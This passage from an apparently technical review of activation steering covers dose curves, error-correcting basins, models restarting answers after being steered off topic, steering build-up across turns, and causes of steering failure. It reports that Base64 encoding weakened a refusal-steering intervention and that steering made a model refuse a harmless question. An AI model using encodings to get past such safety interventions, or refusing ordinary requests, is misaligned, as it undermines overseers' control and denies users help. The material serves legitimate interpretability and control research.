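The same thing happened with real models. In all five experiments that Pinto examined this way, the ratio was above 1 at some doses and below 1 at others. In Llama, it ranged from 0.07 to 1.11. At one dose each, Llama and Qwen2.5-7B had almost equal ratios (1.00 and 1.04), although their midpoints had moved in opposite directions.

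The fitted curves for the two settings level off at heights within 0.013 of each other, so the main difference seems to be the dose. Pinto doesn't conclude that the achievable effects are equal, because refusals can't fall below zero, however many there were at the start.

A fitted curve can also give the wrong midpoint if the doses go too high. In a second OLMo experiment, the agent's effect rose to 0.995 at a dose of 30 and fell to about zero at 43, after the text had become incoherent. The fitted curve followed this drop and put the midpoint 20 units higher than in chat, although the effect first reached one half at a dose 3.6 units lower than in chat. Pinto excluded this experiment.

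No measurement yet predicts the shift reliably. Before testing Gemma, Pinto registered a prediction that the agent would need a larger dose, but it needed a smaller one. Developers therefore have to remeasure the curve in the agent itself, as *Persona Dosing* did after an update to its controller.

### Error-correcting basins

The effect of a shift also depends on how later layers change it. In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (October 2026), Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues looked for basins, regions of hidden-state space where later layers shrink a perturbation. The same layers stretch a perturbation at the boundaries between basins.

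To measure the stretching, they take a hidden state x and a direction u of length one at right angles to it, and move around a circle:

state at angle θ = |x|·(x̂·cos θ + u·sin θ)

Here x̂ is x scaled to length one. Every point on the circle has the same length as x, so only the direction changes. The test passes the points through a few layers and calculates how far the output moves per unit of angle, called its speed. If a turn of 0.1 radians moves the output by 0.2 in one place and by 2 in another, the layers expand differences ten times as much in the second place. The speed dips in basins and peaks at boundaries.

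When the circle passed through two hidden states from real text, a peak usually separated them, whereas artificial states with similar statistics usually shared one basin. The height of the peak distinguished real from artificial pairs with a score of 0.94 to nearly 1, where guessing scores 0.5.

Steering can move a state from one basin to another. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, Finlayson and colleagues found separate basins for refusing and complying. Moving only the first answer token's hidden state into the refusal basin made the model refuse to explain why the sky is blue.

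A more thorough measurement of the effect used Llama 3.1 8B, steered from English to Chinese. The steering vector was the difference between the model's mean layer-16 activations on Wikipedia articles in the two languages. The adaptive method measures the speed along the steering direction for each input and chooses the strength that puts the state at the lowest point of the next basin. If the state is already in the Chinese basin, the method adds nothing. If there is no second basin, which happens in less than 0.5% of cases, it uses the best fixed strength.

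The table gives the percentage of cases in which the most likely next token was Chinese, with the percentage in which it was from another language in parentheses. In the remaining cases, it was a neutral token such as punctuation.

| Choice of strength | Wikipedia | General web text |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, untuned | 59.2 (17.2) | 58.6 (18.7) |
| Fixed, tuned on Wikipedia | 68.1 (11.2) | 74.8 (8.2) |
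| Adaptive | 69.1 (10.6) | 77.9 (6.6) |
| Best possible for each input | 79.1 (4.4) | 82.4 (3.9) |

The adaptive method beats tuned steering by one percentage point on Wikipedia and by three on web text, which the tuning had not included. Finding a new target for each input therefore seems to help most when the text differs from the text used for tuning. But ordinary tuning accounts for most of the improvement over the untuned vector, and the test covers only the next token, not whole texts.

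### A setpoint between two basins

Basins would make some setpoints much easier to use than others. Suppose later layers multiply small differences by 0.2 near the bottom of a basin and by 5 at its boundary. A tracking error of 0.1 at the steered layer then shrinks to 0.02 near the bottom but grows to 0.5 at the boundary. Even a tight bound on tracking error at the steered layer would not prevent this growth, because it happens in later layers.

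A setpoint halfway between English and Chinese would therefore probably produce some texts mostly in English and others mostly in Chinese, because small differences between inputs would push states to one side or the other. The average over many texts could still be half Chinese. The hallucination scores in *Persona Dosing* show a similar pattern.

Inside a basin, by contrast, missing the setpoint does little harm, but raising it from 4 to 5 may also change very little until the state approaches the boundary.

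Finlayson and colleagues didn't test intermediate setpoints. The argument may not apply to gradual properties such as formality, which may have no sharp boundary. A researcher could check this by measuring the speed along the feature direction before choosing a setpoint.

### Models that return to the subject

Some models recover from steering in the middle of an answer. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain things such as how to calculate a probability, and steered each answer towards an unrelated sparse autoencoder feature. A judge model split each answer into attempts wherever the text explicitly started again, for example with "wait, that's not right", and scored each attempt out of 100. The researchers set the steering strength so that the first attempt scored about 30.

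Llama-3.3-70B started again in 7.4% of 4,877 steered answers, and its last attempt was better than its first in 3.8% of all steered answers. The four smaller models stayed below 1%. There were no restarts in 7,892 unsteered answers. Steering towards body positions turned one explanation of probability into an explanation of standing and sitting. The model then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and began a proper explanation, which scored 75 but still included an odd reference to optics.

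A model can restart an answer that steering has pushed off topic without detecting the steering itself, because reading the off-topic text is enough. When McKenzie and colleagues gave an unsteered model the off-topic beginning of such an answer, it started again in 7–13.5% of cases, compared with 2–3% under steering. About 95% of these restarts improved the answer, compared with about half under steering. Continued steering therefore makes the correction harder.

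It's less clear why the text then stays on topic. Steered continuations scored 8.7 on relevance with no text before them, 30.4 after ordinary on-topic text, and 54.5 after the model's own correction. The correction may be a more helpful context, or it may activate something that counteracts the steering. Switching off 26 features associated with self-correction reduced successful recoveries from 3.8% to 2.8% of answers, while switching off random features did not reduce them.

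Instructing a model to stop when it goes off topic raised the rate of successful recoveries to 14.8%. A response curve measured without such an instruction could therefore overestimate the effect of steering in a product that uses one. The experiments don't show whether models resist steering that suits the request, such as a change of tone. The recovery rate includes only explicit restarts, so any silent recoveries would add to it.

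### Steering that builds up over a conversation

In longer conversations, too much steering seems to be a more common problem than too little. The model's attention blocks read stored information from earlier tokens, so the effects of old shifts remain while the method adds new ones. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) tuned several methods on the first reply of Qwen3-8B and kept the settings for 20 turns. The share of replies that were both fluent and about the requested concept fell from 36% to 10% with contrastive activation addition, which produced repetitive loops, and from 52% to 37% with Linear-AcT. The paper's own method did best; its share fell from 93% to 80%. Its replies mentioned the concept slightly more often by the end, so the loss was in fluency.

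*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compared three methods in 40 ten-turn conversations with models that had become dismissive. All three restored compassion, but one made the text less coherent as the conversation went on.

Steering less often may avoid the build-up. *VERS* (2026) adds a vector to a reasoning model only at paragraph breaks, about 36 times per answer. This removed 99–100% of detected expressions of doubt at every position up to the 50th paragraph, and repetition fell over the course of the answer. The comparison is indirect because the studies used different models and goals.

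### Four causes of failure

The output alone doesn't show why a steered text missed its target, but measurements at several points can distinguish between four causes. Feature directions differ between layers, so a measurement at a later layer has to use that layer's own direction and compare the steered run with an unsteered one.

| Cause | Feature strength at the steered layer | Feature strength in later layers | Text |
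|---|---|---|---|
| The internal target was missed | off target | usually off target | too little or too much of the property |
| Later layers undid the shift | on target | close to its unsteered value | hardly changed |
| The direction stood for something else | on target | still shifted | unchanged, or changed in another way |
| The judge measured something else | on target | still shifted | human readers disagree with the score |

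Steering can fail because the activations miss their target, as when Activation-LQR stops short of its setpoint, or because the target is wrong, as when a threshold set for English doesn't suit another language. But many failures occur when steering does shift the activations. In one case from Ding and colleagues, which used Inference-Time Intervention on Llama-2-13B, Base64 encoding lowered the refusal score from 0.75 to 0.49. Yet the average length of the shift in the hidden state rose from 54.7 to 62.4, and its direction became more consistent between inputs. Pinto found that each unit of the steering coefficient moved Llama's hidden state 19% further when the model ran as an agent than in chat, but the agent still needed a higher coefficient.

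**Later layers may partly undo the shift.** In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven model families, when the model processes ordinary text, each layer partly reverses what the previous layer added. The cosine between the contributions of neighboring layers averaged about −0.2. When they changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer adjusted its correction accordingly. They suggest this is one reason steering needs such large shifts, but layers may not reverse an added steering vector the way they reverse normal contributions.

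Later layers damp changes in some directions more than in others. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) rotated hidden states at an early layer and measured how far they had to turn before the state near the end of the model changed substantially. The states had to turn further along an even mixture of two feature directions than along either direction alone. The fitted curve implies a difference of only about 5% for two equally sensitive directions, but random directions showed no such pattern. An imprecise steering vector, which mixes several features, may therefore lose slightly more of its effect in later layers than a vector for a single feature.

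**The direction stood for something other than the intended behavior.** The preference for "A" or "B" that Tan and colleagues found is a sign of this. A vector can also produce the right answer without recreating the state that normally leads to it. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) steered Qwen to put verbs into the past tense and Llama to translate English into Spanish. For reference, they took the hidden states from a run that performed the task and copied them into one layer and all later layers. The steering vectors achieved 54% of this effect in Qwen and 82% in Llama, but they were 77 and 26 times as long, respectively, as the natural difference between the states. Copying the natural state into the steered layer alone achieved less than 2%, and a steering vector of natural length was similarly weak.

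In these two cases, a setpoint equal to the natural state would have been almost useless, even if a controller reached it accurately. Other states do work as setpoints. Shih and colleagues also trained models to write down a running state while following a series of moves. When they changed the internal value of a written state in one of these models, the model's next step followed the new value in 80% of cases on one version of the task and 91% on another.

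McKenzie and colleagues first tried a broader judge that also gave credit for gradual returns to the subject. It gave its highest-rated samples an average score of 8.2, but people who didn't know its ratings gave the same samples 3.3, so the team didn't use it for their results. Controlling the hidden state more accurately would not correct such an error, so researchers also need to check the judge against human ratings under the new conditions.
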